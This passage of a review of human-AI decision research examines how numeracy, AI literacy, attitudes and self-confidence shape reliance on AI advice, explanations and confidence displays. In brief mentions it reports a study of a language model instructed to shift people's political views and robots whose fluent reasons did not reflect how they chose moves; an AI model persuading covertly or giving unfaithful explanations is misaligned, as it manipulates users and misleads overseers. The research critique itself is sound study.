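*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports a much larger survey, of 1,921 people in 20 countries, that used a 14-question test of statistical literacy instead of a self-rating. Statistical literacy overlaps with numeracy but covers more advanced topics, such as sampling and correlation. Participants then read 12 short scenarios and rated how likely they would be to trust an algorithm and recommend it to others. Half of the scenarios had low stakes, such as choosing a restaurant, and half had high stakes, such as hiring staff, advising a court or controlling a car's brakes.

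People with higher scores trusted algorithms more when the stakes were low and less when the stakes were high. In scenarios with an explanation, the statistical model implies that someone who answered every test question correctly would rate low-stakes algorithms about 0.6 points higher on a 0-to-5 scale than someone who answered none correctly, and high-stakes algorithms about 0.6 points lower. Averaging the ratings across all 12 scenarios would have hidden most of these opposite effects.

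The survey also varied whether each scenario included an explanation, which was a sentence naming the statistical method and mentioning its good performance. Including it made no difference on average. But in low-stakes scenarios, leaving it out lowered trust by about a quarter of a point among people with perfect test scores, and not among people with the lowest scores. Perhaps only statistically literate people could understand a phrase like "clustering learning methods", or they may have paid more attention to the claim of good performance. Nobody could use the explanation to check a particular decision, because it was the same for every case the algorithm might handle.

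The high-stakes result contrasts with the skin lesion experiment, where people who said they knew statistics followed the AI more on a potentially fatal disease. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. The first used test scores and measured general wariness of algorithms in court, while the skin lesion experiment used self-ratings and measured how people responded when an AI disagreed with them about a mole.

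The survey paper's proposed explanation is that statistically literate people understand better where algorithms fail. This is plausible, but the scenarios had no right answers, so greater distrust may or may not reflect good judgement. The participants were also young, averaging 26, and were recruited through social media. Only 59% of the original 3,260 provided complete data, and people who found the statistics questions hard may have been more likely to give up.

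### Guidance alongside the display

*The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?* (Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn, 2025) came closest to testing the role of numeracy in decisions made with AI advice. Its main analysis, planned in advance, compared groups of people who received different kinds of help. Adding a display of the AI's uncertainty to its recommendations did not improve people's decisions or their understanding of the AI.

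The display worked better with added guidance explaining what people and the AI system were each capable of. People who got both were significantly better at keeping their own right answers when the AI was wrong, and their overall performance improved somewhat. This makes sense if the hard part is comparing the AI's figure with one's own chance of being right, because even a clear confidence display describes only the AI's side.

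In an exploratory analysis, performance depended on the difficulty, uncertainty and type of the cases rather than on people's numeracy, need for cognition or familiarity with the format. This counts against the idea that numeracy is the main obstacle. Numeracy could still play a smaller role, because a display could help numerate people and hurt others even if numeracy were unrelated to overall performance. The plant and animal experiment by Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues suggests that experience with the subject doesn't determine who can use a probability either.

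### Learning what the figure means

People may not need to understand a percentage if they can learn from experience what it tends to mean. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people coloured dots for a second, then an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and each person saw one of four versions of the AI.

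| AI's confidence | People's accuracy, first 10 rounds | People's accuracy, last 10 of 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that low confidence meant a right answer | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence that was too high or too low within 50 rounds, which took about nine minutes. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for. In the group that saw it, 44% of people were still right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

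Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If *c* is the AI's displayed confidence and *v* is how likely a person thinks it is to be right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c)).

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how much weight they give the figure. Someone who takes the figure at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. After each round, the person compares *v* with what happened and adjusts both numbers, with larger adjustments after bigger surprises. On average, people began with *b* at 0.60 and *w* at 0.69, so a typical newcomer would read "72%" as about 78%. Starting weights varied widely between people.

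Among people shown reversed confidence, those who learned ended up with a strongly negative *w*, which was the correct adjustment. The others ended up near zero, so they had stopped using the confidence figure but had not learned to reverse it. In the model, this difference comes from slower learning, but that nearly restates the result, because Li and Steyvers had grouped people by their performance in the later rounds. They gave no numeracy test, so the slow learners may have been less numerate, less attentive or unwilling to believe that an AI's confidence could be reversed.

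The task was also easier than using a real confidence display. Even the standard version was not calibrated, because the formula that generated the figures implies that an answer marked 70% was right more than 99% of the time. People needed only to find a cut-off above which to say "correct". With a calibrated display, 30% of answers marked 70% would be wrong, and people would take longer to learn how to use the figures. Outside the laboratory, a patient who photographs a mole may wait weeks for a biopsy result or never get one. Participants also had no answer of their own, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could compare the AI's chance of being right with theirs.

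Expressing confidence in words can also avoid relying on numeracy. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI whose confidence was described as high, medium or low. They chose words partly because people interpret the same percentage differently. Accuracy rose by 20 points when the confidence was "calibrated" and by 2 points when it was "miscalibrated".

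But Fregosi and colleagues applied these terms to single puzzles, calling advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated otherwise. Calibration usually describes a system over many cases, and everyone in this experiment used the same system, whose confidence labels were accurate on eight puzzles and misleading on seven. The result shows that people followed the labels, which helped when the labels were accurate, but not how much people would gain from a calibrated system. The puzzles also differed between the two conditions and came in a fixed order.

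Fregosi and colleagues did not measure which people the labels misled, and they list reasoning ability and experience with AI among the individual differences they left out. Verbal labels may save people from having to interpret percentages, but people can't tell from "high confidence" whether the AI is more likely to be right than they are.

### How little evidence uses a numeracy test

Only a quarter of people believe that using AI tools requires good numeracy skills, according to Policy Connect's *Count on It* (2026). Tuckett-Jones explains in *Count on it* that the National Numeracy Leadership Council commissioned the research, which included an Ipsos survey of over 2,000 UK adults. Policy Connect argues that people need numerical reasoning to challenge AI outputs and notice when something looks wrong. This may well be true, but experiments have not established it for confidence displays.

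Among the studies above, only Schäfer and colleagues related numeracy to people's decisions with AI advice, in an exploratory analysis. Cao and colleagues relied on self-rated familiarity with statistics. The 20-country survey used a proper test but recorded stated trust instead of decisions. Freeman and colleagues used the Berlin Numeracy Test and several easier questions, but asked about risks from a virus rather than an AI. Their study shows that a good numeracy measure fits into a 25-minute online survey with thousands of people, so AI experiments could include one.

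Format experiments can show which display works better on average for the participants, but not that numeracy is the reason. A frequency display might help because it makes the arithmetic easier, because it makes clear what the number counts, or because a longer sentence slows people down. If numeracy is the reason, people with low numeracy scores should gain more from the easier format than people with high scores. Testing this requires a numeracy test before the task and far more than a dozen people per display.

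Researchers could also find out where people go wrong by asking them first what "72% confident" means, then how likely their own answer is to be right, and finally for a decision. If less numerate people misread the figure, better wording should help them. But if people at every level of numeracy misjudge their own accuracy, rewording the figure won't fix that, and it would be better to show them guidance or feedback on their past answers.

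## Interviews, tests and training studies on AI literacy

Someone may understand what "72% confident" means without knowing how the system arrived at the figure or when the system tends to fail. AI literacy should provide that knowledge. Studies so far suggest that knowing about AI changes what people look for in an explanation. There is much less evidence that it helps them reject wrong advice, because few of the studies measured decisions and many relied on participants to rate their own knowledge.

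### Three robots that behave identically

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared 96 students on an undergraduate AI course with 83 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone was 25 or younger, and the two groups had similar levels of education. The researchers used a knowledge test, self-ratings and a question about past courses to exclude people whose knowledge of AI fell between that of the two groups.

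Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched six videos of three robots succeeding and failing. The robots used the same algorithm and made the same moves, differing only in the messages they displayed.

| Message with each move | Which group ranked this robot higher? |
|---|---|
| A sentence giving a reason for the move | No clear difference |
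| A sentence naming the move, such as "I will move right" | People without an AI background |
| Unlabelled numbers, which were the robot's estimates of how good each possible move was | AI students |

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence, understandability and how much confidence they inspired, and explained their rankings in writing. The robot that gave reasons came first overall. The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the plain statements, yet they ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that named its moves.

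The students' written answers help explain this. Many took numbers as a sign that a robot was following a method. One did not understand the robot's method but could see that it was calculating something, and saw no sign that the robot that named its moves was making decisions. Others expected to use the numbers for repairs. "As an engineer, I want to fix things," one wrote, adding that numbers, unlike language, are concrete.

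Some people without an AI background also saw the numbers as a sign of intelligence, but for nearly the opposite reason. One could not understand the output and therefore "deemed it to be intelligent", while others associated numbers with precision. On every other quality, this group preferred the plain statements to the numbers. A robot that announced a move and then made it seemed to be working properly, even though it never gave a reason.

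Ehsan and colleagues call the students' faith in numbers unwarranted. The students were right that an algorithm produced the numbers, and a few worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest number. But they wrongly thought the other robots had no method. They also overestimated how useful the numbers would be for repairs, since the numbers gave the robot's estimate of how good each move would be, but not the reasons for it.

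The fluent reasons also deserve suspicion. Participants praised them for sounding human, and one student saw a "good command of English deep enough to get at the why". But a language system produced these plausible reasons, phrasing them as if a person had made the moves and were thinking aloud. They did not record how the robot had chosen its moves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes related experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people. Longer explanations made them more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

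It is also unclear whether studying AI caused the students' preference for numbers. People who already like numbers are more likely to choose a technical degree, and the comparison group had no programming knowledge. A comparison with engineering students who had never studied AI would have helped separate these possibilities.

### Novices and experts using SHAP

SHAP is a tool that scores how much each feature of a case, such as a passenger's age, raised or lowered a model's prediction relative to its average prediction. To score a feature, SHAP adds the features in different orders and averages how much the prediction changes when it adds that feature. The scores for one case therefore add up to the difference between its prediction and the average.

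Earlier studies of data scientists had raised concerns that explanation tools such as SHAP encourage inappropriate reliance on a model's outputs. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) asked whether experience changes how people use these tools. They had 23 data scientists think aloud while exploring records of the Titanic's passengers and a model that predicted who survived. Participants had a SHAP tutorial and a set of SHAP charts, and could write their own code. Afterwards they answered ten multiple-choice questions and discussed what they had done.

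The researchers used an objective test of AI literacy to divide participants into 12 experts and 11 novices. Novices scored between 33% and 66% and experts at least 67%, although they moved a few people between groups after hearing them describe their experience. Everyone in the study was between 21 and 30, so the experts were early in their careers.

Experts began with the data and formed hypotheses about who had survived. They looked closely at one chart of each kind and skimmed the rest. Many never worked out how SHAP calculated its scores and went back to methods they knew. Novices spent more of their time on the tutorial (12% versus 9%), studied the charts closely and returned to them before answering questions. One novice described SHAP as more accurate than their own intuition.

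Both habits led to mistakes. Several experts noticed signs of bias in the output and blamed SHAP, although the data or the model was at fault. Only two recognised that SHAP had revealed the problem rather than caused it. One novice misremembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, and then judged that a prediction fitted this pattern. Another novice correctly read the charts as showing the opposite.

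Novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and experts 74.2%. Naqvi and colleagues attribute this difference to different styles of analysis, but it may be due to chance. The sample was small, and a 95% interval calculated from the published figures runs from novices scoring about 8 points lower than experts to 21 points higher. The questions also concerned the model's outputs and the charts that explained them, which favoured people who had just studied those charts. The scores are therefore a poor guide to who would notice a misleading explanation. Both groups rated their confidence in their answers at roughly 6 on a seven-point scale.

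### What people's reasons can establish

Interviews and written answers can reveal reasoning that an accuracy score would miss. The written answers show that at least some participants did not understand the robot with numbers, though a designer who knew only that people trusted it might conclude that they did. Watching experts blame SHAP for faults in the data also suggests a specific remedy, such as a warning that an odd-looking explanation may accurately describe an odd model.

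These sessions cannot establish how common such reasoning is. Naqvi and colleagues stopped recruiting when new sessions no longer added new themes, which is a sensible way to collect a range of behaviours but doesn't produce a representative sample of data scientists. If two experts in 12 diagnosed a problem correctly, the true proportion could be anywhere from a few percent to nearly half.

These findings also cannot show how the reasoning affects decisions. People who watched the robots had nothing to accept or reject, so we do not know whether the students who admired the numbers would have followed a robot into the lava. People do not always know why they prefer something, either. A participant may like a robot's friendly tone but give a more respectable reason when asked. To measure the effect on decisions, researchers would have to give people both right and wrong advice with each kind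 of message.

### Testing literacy or asking about it

Early evidence suggested that technical knowledge might not protect people from bad advice. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) describes people who followed a system's wrong recommendation even though they could usually do the task alone, saw that the system had very low confidence and had the expertise to understand what that meant. They did, however, disregard wrong recommendations more often than right ones.

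Studies of whether more literate people do better need a measure of AI literacy, and self-ratings are a weak one. Naqvi and colleagues began recruiting with both a self-rating scale and an objective test, but dropped the scale because almost everyone rated themselves highly. According to The Debrief's *Think Your Student Can Pass an AI Literacy Test?*, researchers at Monash University who developed a test of generative AI literacy also found that students overestimated their ability.

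Self-rating scales also tend to measure things other than knowledge. The eight-question scale in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) includes questions about how often people use generative AI and whether they always follow ethical principles when using it. A careless daily user could score well on the first, and a cautious person who knows nothing about AI could score well on the second. On a negatively worded question, 15 of the 121 participants agreed that they were "never alert" to privacy and security issues. Some of them probably missed the word "never". Answers to this question correlated at only 0.19 with the total for the other seven.

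But objective tests can be unreliable too. In the first round of recruitment for the SHAP study, 400 people scored highly on the test, but most of those the researchers interviewed lacked the knowledge their scores implied and were using generative AI during the sessions. The researchers discarded that round and recruited again through university newsletters, professional groups and trusted contacts. Scores on unsupervised online tests may now reflect chatbot use rather than knowledge.

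### Literacy and overconfidence

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about AI literacy. In the study, 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test, with ChatGPT on the same screen. They had to send it at least one message per problem, with no upper limit.

Participants solved 13.0 problems on average but believed they had solved 16.5. In an earlier study, 3,543 people without AI had averaged 9.5 on the same problems, while ChatGPT averaged 13.7 when the researchers ran it alone.

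Participants then rated their own AI literacy by answering 31 questions on technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. People who claimed more technical understanding solved about as many problems as everyone else but overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was 0.21, so someone one standard deviation above average in claimed understanding overestimated by roughly 0.8 of a problem more than the average person. Critical appraisal and practical use had no clear connection with overestimation.

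Fernandes and colleagues summarise this as a link between higher AI literacy and less accurate self-assessment. That goes too far, because participants rated both their own literacy and their own performance. People who tend to rate themselves highly may do so on both, regardless of their actual literacy or performance. Participants also rated their literacy after estimating their scores, so a feeling that the session had gone well could have raised both ratings.

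The correlation would be more worrying if it came from a knowledge test. Even then, it would not show that AI was responsible, because every participant in this experiment used ChatGPT. People who overrate their technical knowledge might overestimate their scores just as much without it. A second experiment with 452 people included a group without AI and paid participants for judging their performance accurately. It reproduced the general pattern, but any bias that comes from people rating themselves would also produce that pattern.

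Participants rated their confidence after each problem, averaging 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. People who claimed to know more about AI were more confident overall, but none of the three kinds of self-rated literacy was clearly related to how well a person's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### Literacy and willingness to use AI

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, mostly measured AI literacy with multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions rather than self-ratings. Lower scores predicted greater receptivity to AI, but 64% of 301 online participants expected people who know more about AI to want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company would have aimed AI products at more knowledgeable customers.

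In most of the studies, people who scored lower on the test were keener to use AI.

| Participants | What the researchers measured | Change per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use AI for written assignments | −0.05 |
| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months | −0.09 |
| 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a person, five tasks | −0.10 |
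| 1,000 online participants | Interest in AI products | −0.04 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person, 26 tasks | −0.05 |
| 1,006 online participants, some judging tasks that seem to need human qualities | Preference for AI over a person | −0.12 |
| The rest of the same 1,006, judging other tasks | Preference for AI over a person | +0.08 |

The rows use different scales and tests, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable. The undergraduates' scale ran from 1 (not using AI) to 5 (handing in its work unchanged), and a difference of ten correct answers was associated with a difference of half a point on that scale. Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries and found an association in the same direction, but they measured a country's literacy by its AI jobs, coursework and programming activity, which may have little to do with what most of its citizens know.

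One proposed explanation is that AI seems more magical to people who do not know how it works. They might think a program needs a sense of humour to predict whether a joke is funny, and be impressed that it has one. Someone who knows that the program can do this by matching patterns is less impressed. People with higher AI literacy rated AI as more capable and feared it less, so doubts about its ability cannot explain their reluctance to use it.

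The last row of the table matters most for AI advice. When a task seemed to need logic or calculation instead of feelings or humour, the relationship reversed, and more literate people were keener on AI. Estimating the risk of a loan looks much more like calculation than writing a love poem does. So the headline result may not apply to many of the decisions that researchers study, and the opposite could even be true.

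These studies also measured whether people wanted to use AI, not whether they accepted its right advice and rejected its wrong advice. Someone who rarely uses a chatbot may still believe everything it produces. Cheating on the online tests is unlikely to explain the negative relationship between AI literacy and wanting to use AI, because a person who used a chatbot to answer the questions would look both literate and fond of AI, which would tend to hide that relationship.

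Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, studied how people differ in what they do while using AI. They asked 85 people to play a homeowner and use GPT-4o to find five ways to cut energy use. They divided participants into four groups by how they rated their own AI literacy and knowledge of home energy, then compared the groups on 20 measures of how they worked and what they concluded.

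Only one measure, the rate at which people identified the relevant appliances, differed significantly (p = 0.037), and AI literacy seemed to account for the difference. Jung and colleagues suggest that language models may have an equalising effect. But 20 tests would be expected to produce about one significant result by chance even if literacy had no effect. With about 21 people per group, the study could also have missed moderate differences. It is therefore weak evidence either way on whether literacy matters here.

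Where researchers have tested whether AI literacy moderates an effect, the differences are small. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) reports that students who relied more on language models felt that their writing was more original, and that the link was somewhat stronger among more AI-literate students. The interaction explained 0.8% of the variation in their answers. These answers were students' own judgments of originality, which can't be checked against a right answer.

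### Teaching people before they use AI

Trials that randomly assign people to a lesson in AI can give better evidence about cause than any of these comparisons. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) examines how such lessons affect people without technical training. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) proposes a more hands-on lesson, in which people debug an AI system, meant to help them rely on it more appropriately afterwards.

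A lesson can raise AI literacy scores without improving a skill people need. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned how language models work by role-playing the training of one. They scored higher overall on a literacy scale than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), with the largest difference in data literacy. But the groups barely differed on the scale's two items about AI persuasion. For example, their average ratings of their own ability to recognise it were 5.5 and 5.4.

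*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with a language model instructed to change their political views. Some of them first read a brief warning that such models can be set up to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in their beliefs by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%) and did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI in general.

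These experiments are the strongest evidence that a little AI literacy can change how people respond to a model. But resisting persuasion is different from using advice well. The warning was true of every conversation in the experiments, so it was reasonable for people to become more resistant. An AI that labels moles or assesses loans is usually designed to be accurate, and a warning that made people resist all its advice would reduce deference without helping them find the errors.

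By the gain formula, such a warning would hurt people who are less accurate than the AI and help those who are more accurate, so teaching scepticism could widen the gap between them.

*Knowing about Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports an experiment with 249 people that used a tutorial to show participants that the AI's advice could be wrong. The tutorial led those who had overestimated their own performance to rely on the AI more appropriately, but it may have made reliance less appropriate among those who had underestimated themselves. Its effect seems to have depended on what people believed about their own ability, as well as on what they learned about AI.

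## Surveys and experiments on prior attitudes and self-confidence

People's prior opinions of machines and of themselves affect how readily they take an AI system's advice. It is less clear whether these opinions also change how explanations affect them. The best evidence is on self-confidence, and it shows that people who are sure of their own answer follow an AI less often. Claims that explanations are most misleading for people who are unsure are based on weaker comparisons.

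### More acceptance or a different effect

A general attitude to AI is an opinion of the technology as a whole, such as whether it will do more good than harm. Trust propensity is different, because a person may think AI is bad for society and still follow a satnav's wrong directions. In this research, self-confidence means how likely a person thinks their own answer is to be right, and it can change from one question to the next.

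Trust in AI, general attitude toward it, and self-confidence can all affect how much advice people accept without changing the effect of an explanation, but each could also moderate that effect. An explanation might make less difference to trusting people because they already accept most advice or don't bother to read the reason. General attitude could affect how people read an explanation, since enthusiasts may look for signs that the AI is right, while critics may look for faults and find some even in good advice. People who are sure of their own answer may dismiss the AI's before reading any explanation, whereas those who are unsure may use the explanation to decide.

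### Attitudes measured before and after use

He and colleagues measured trust propensity before participants used the AI, which is the right order. They report that it strongly influenced how much people trusted the system. But this finding doesn't show whether explanations helped trusting and wary people by different amounts. The 20-country survey of statistical literacy doesn't show this either, because it measured trust as an outcome rather than as a prior attitude.

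Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, asked 257 medical students about their attitudes to AI only after the students had answered 15 questions with its help. The experiment may have changed those attitudes, and grouping students by them can make attitudes appear to moderate the effect of explanations when they do not.

Suppose that 40 people in every 100 like AI and accept 80% of its advice, and the other 60 dislike it and accept 50%. An explanation changes nobody's acceptance, but it makes 20 of those 60 say afterwards that they like AI. Researchers who group people by these later answers will find that people who like AI accepted 80% of the advice without the explanation and 70% with it. The explanation will seem to have made people who like AI more sceptical, but the average fell only because 20 people who accept less advice joined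 that group.

An attitude scale given beforehand avoids this problem and can show who is likely to accept advice or refuse to use a tool at all. But a wary person may reject good advice along with bad, so the scale alone cannot show who benefits.

### Explanations that clash with what people believe

People also hold beliefs about the subject of the advice, and an explanation can conflict with these even when the advice does not. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, studied such conflicts in a field experiment at a public employment service, where counsellors used a model that predicted which jobseekers were at risk of long-term unemployment. Counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature that conflicted with their beliefs about it. For example, a counsellor might think that a degree protects people from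 unemployment, but see a degree listed as raising someone's risk.

Wan and colleagues argue that when a counsellor disagrees with the model about a feature, the disagreement draws attention to that feature and away from others that matter, so the counsellor gives it too much weight. The evidence comes from professionals doing their real job, which is rare in this field. But the counsellors brought their own beliefs to the study, so those who disagreed with the model may also have differed from their colleagues in experience or skill.

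An AI explanation that conflicts with a person's belief can be useful if the belief is sound. A dermatologist who reads that a mole is a melanoma because its edge is smooth has good reason to doubt the AI's diagnosis, since an uneven edge is the warning sign. Hiding every disputed feature would remove this chance to catch a mistake.

Agreement also carries a risk of *confirmation bias*, the habit of seeking or reading evidence in a way that fits what one already believes. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) gives a theoretical example with two job candidates. The explanation for one prediction cites a PhD, and the other cites an online course certificate. A manager who believes that a PhD makes people better at the job will feel surer about the first prediction, even if the AI's predictions are unbiased. If the reasons a person likes are no more common with right advice than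 with wrong advice, confirmation bias has the same result as deference.

Prior beliefs also distort tests of how well people understand an AI. In one common test, people predict the AI's answer. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) points out that this is easier when the AI answers as people expect. People may therefore score well even if the explanation didn't help them.

People may also mistake their own reasoning for the AI's. In *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2025), 112 people used advice from an AI to predict whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year. Participants who saw only the AI's predictions did not rate their understanding of it significantly lower than those who also saw explanations did. But in a later test, none of the predictions-only group could identify the fact that had most influenced the AI in a particular case, compared with 64%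 of those who had seen explanations.

### Being sure of one's own answer

In Cohen and colleagues' study of visual puzzles, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that contradicted the person's own (95% interval 25% to 55%). At that rate, someone with a 50% chance of switching at one level of confidence would have a 37% chance at the next. The analysis covered 206 disagreements between 27 students and the AI and adjusted for whether each was right, so it describes willingness to take advice, not skill in choosing which advice to take. The published figures imply that the AI was right in 108 of the 206 disagreements, so refusing its answer was often sensible.

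The students made these choices before seeing an explanation. Cohen and colleagues then tested whether confidence mattered more when the explanation was a heatmap or a written reason. They found no clear difference, but the interval for the ratio of the two effects runs from 0.56 to 1.59, so a sizeable difference in either direction is possible. Everyone in this test saw either a heatmap or a written reason, so it can't show whether explanations affect confident and unconfident people differently. The confidence result also comes only from the visual puzzles, not the logic questions, where written reasons helped most.

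Papantonis and Belle varied self-confidence through their choice of cases. They picked profiles of 56 people and sorted them into four groups, by whether participants tended to be sure or unsure about the person's salary and whether the AI did. Each participant judged 16 profiles, four from each group. Because every participant judged profiles from all four groups, differences in personality cannot explain the results, and the study describes people's confidence in particular cases rather than different kinds of people.

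One group saw only the AI's prediction. A second group also saw the AI's confidence, and a third saw both of these and the AI's success rate for each answer. The fourth saw all of this plus charts of how much each fact had counted toward the prediction. AI help improved accuracy mainly when people were unsure and the AI's confidence was high, as the belief-updating account predicts. This improvement was significant in every group except the third. When people were sure and the AI's confidence was low, its advice made almost no difference.

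When both were sure, accuracy fell slightly, and the fall was significant only in the chart group. Papantonis and Belle suggest that explanations combined with high AI confidence may have led people to rely on the AI a little too much. But they looked at 16 combinations of display and confidence, so one significant result could easily be chance. They also excluded people from the chart group who failed a short test on reading charts, so this group may have been more careful than the others from the start.

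Self-reported reliance is a more direct test. People said they relied on the AI about 13% less when they were sure of their own answer. The effect of the display depended on the AI's confidence, but there was no evidence that it depended on the person's confidence.

Trust moved in the opposite direction. Participants rated their trust in the AI's prediction about 7% higher when they were sure of their own answer, perhaps because they trusted predictions that matched it. When participants switched to the AI's answer, they reported 66% more reliance than when they did not, but only 8% more trust. A system that responds to a user's current trust could therefore get opposite signals from the user's ratings and behavior.

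Agreement with the AI is also a poor sign of reliance. In 29% of the cases where the person and the AI agreed, the person rated their reliance below 3 out of 7. He et al. describe a similar difference between trust and reliance in Schaffer et al.'s experiment with the Diner's Dilemma game, where people who considered themselves very familiar with the task trusted an intelligent assistant more but relied on it less.

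### People who overrate their score

He and colleagues studied how overestimating one's own skill relates to reliance on AI. Participants answered six logic questions with advice from an AI that was right on four of them, then estimated how many they had got right. People who overestimated their score had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who estimated correctly. The overestimators were also less accurate (45% against 61%). He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate their performance tend to rely too little on AI.

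The cause could also run the other way, because taking less advice can lower a person's score and so make them appear to overrate themselves. Suppose two people each get three questions right alone, and each guesses at the end that they got four. One follows the AI in every disagreement and gets four, while the other never follows it and stays at three. Only the second person counts as overrating their performance, although both gave the same estimate.

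Half of the participants also saw highlighting on the passages that most influenced the AI's answer. Among people who overestimated their score, the highlighting did not significantly change accuracy or reliance. This is weak evidence about whether self-confidence moderates the effect of explanations, because the highlighting didn't clearly help participants overall either, and only 28% of those who saw it rated it helpful.

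The tutorial result has a similar weakness. Accuracy fell from 73% before the tutorial to 55% after it among people who had underestimated their score, and rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated it. But people who underestimate their score have often been lucky, and those who overestimate it have often been unlucky. Both groups should therefore move back towards the average in the next round even if the tutorial does nothing, an effect called regression to the mean. In the second round, people who had taken the tutorial did not perform significantly differently from those who had not, so it may have had no effect on either group.

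### Did explanations mislead unsure medical students most?

Khanna and colleagues come closest to testing whether explanations work differently on sure and unsure people. Each question described a patient and offered five drugs. Medical students spread 100 points across the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be the right one, saw GPT-4o's recommendation, then spread the points again. They earned more for putting more points on the right drug. GPT-4o was right on 73% of the questions, while the students had averaged 62% on a similar test without help.

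The researchers randomly assigned students to see the recommendation with or without a written reason. When the AI was right, the reason raised the average number of points on the right drug from 87.4 to 93.7. When the AI was wrong, it lowered the average from 14.3 to 9.4. The net effect was a gain of 3.3 points because the AI was usually right. This is good evidence that the written reasons increased deference.

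Khanna and colleagues also randomly varied whether students saw one recommended drug or two with percentages, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, seeing its reasons lowered students' performance by 6.6 points with percentages and 3.1 points without. The researchers conclude that percentages increased the harm, but the difference of 3.5 points is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

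The researchers then split the students at the median twice, once by the accuracy of their first answers and once by their confidence, measured by how heavily they had concentrated their points on a few drugs.

| Students | Effect of a reason when the AI was right | Effect of a reason when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled and sure | +5.0 points | −5.9 points |
| Skilled and unsure | +3.6 points | −12.4 points |
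| Less skilled and sure | +14.9 points | −3.7 points |
| Less skilled and unsure | +4.8 points | −3.0 points |

From an exploratory analysis, Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations harm skilled people with appropriate doubts most, but none of the interactions with skill or confidence was significant when the AI was wrong. Skilled students who were unsure lost 6.5 points more than those who were sure, with a standard error of about 6. Among less skilled students, the unsure lost slightly less than the sure. The clearest interaction was among less skilled students when the AI was right. Explanations helped those who were sure by about 10 points more than those who were unsure.

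The broader claim, that explanations mislead unsure people in general, comes from an undated earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*. Its introduction reports a loss of 14.4 points for unsure students, but in the results that figure is for students whose first answer was right, regardless of how sure they were. When Khanna and colleagues sorted students into quarters by confidence, the least confident quarter lost 3.7 points, less than the second and third quarters (5.3 and 7.8) but more than the most confident (3.0).

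The draft shows a steadier pattern for skill. When the AI was wrong, seeing a reason lowered the points students put on the right drug by 2.6, 4.6, 5.2 and 10.0, from the least to the most accurate quarter. But skilled students also had more to lose, as the public did compared with physicians in the skin-disease study. The most accurate quarter would have put 25.5 points on the right drug without a reason, and lost 39% of them with one. The next two quarters lost 39% and 40%, and the least accurate quarter lost 28%. Explanations may therefore have swayed most students to a similar degree.

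The measure of skill could also have been better, because it came from first answers during the main task, when students had already seen AI advice on earlier questions. All of them had taken a ten-question test before the researchers assigned them to a display, and sorting them by that test would have ruled out any influence of the displays on how they were grouped.

Self-confidence can protect people from bad advice only if they tend to be more confident when they are right. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, and students who saw them were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation,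 unlike in the drug experiment.

Khanna and colleagues also argue against using confidence to decide who should see explanations, and propose using skill instead. They estimate that showing explanations only to less skilled students would raise those students' accuracy by 4.7 points, while showing them to everyone would raise average accuracy by 3.3 points. The less skilled students are half of the total, so targeting them would raise average accuracy across all students by about 2.4 points, less than showing explanations to everyone.

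## Field trials and audits of gaps between users

A display can raise average accuracy and still leave the weakest users further behind. Buçinca and colleagues looked for this effect, known in public health as *intervention-generated inequality*, in their study of cognitive forcing.

### From smoking campaigns to software

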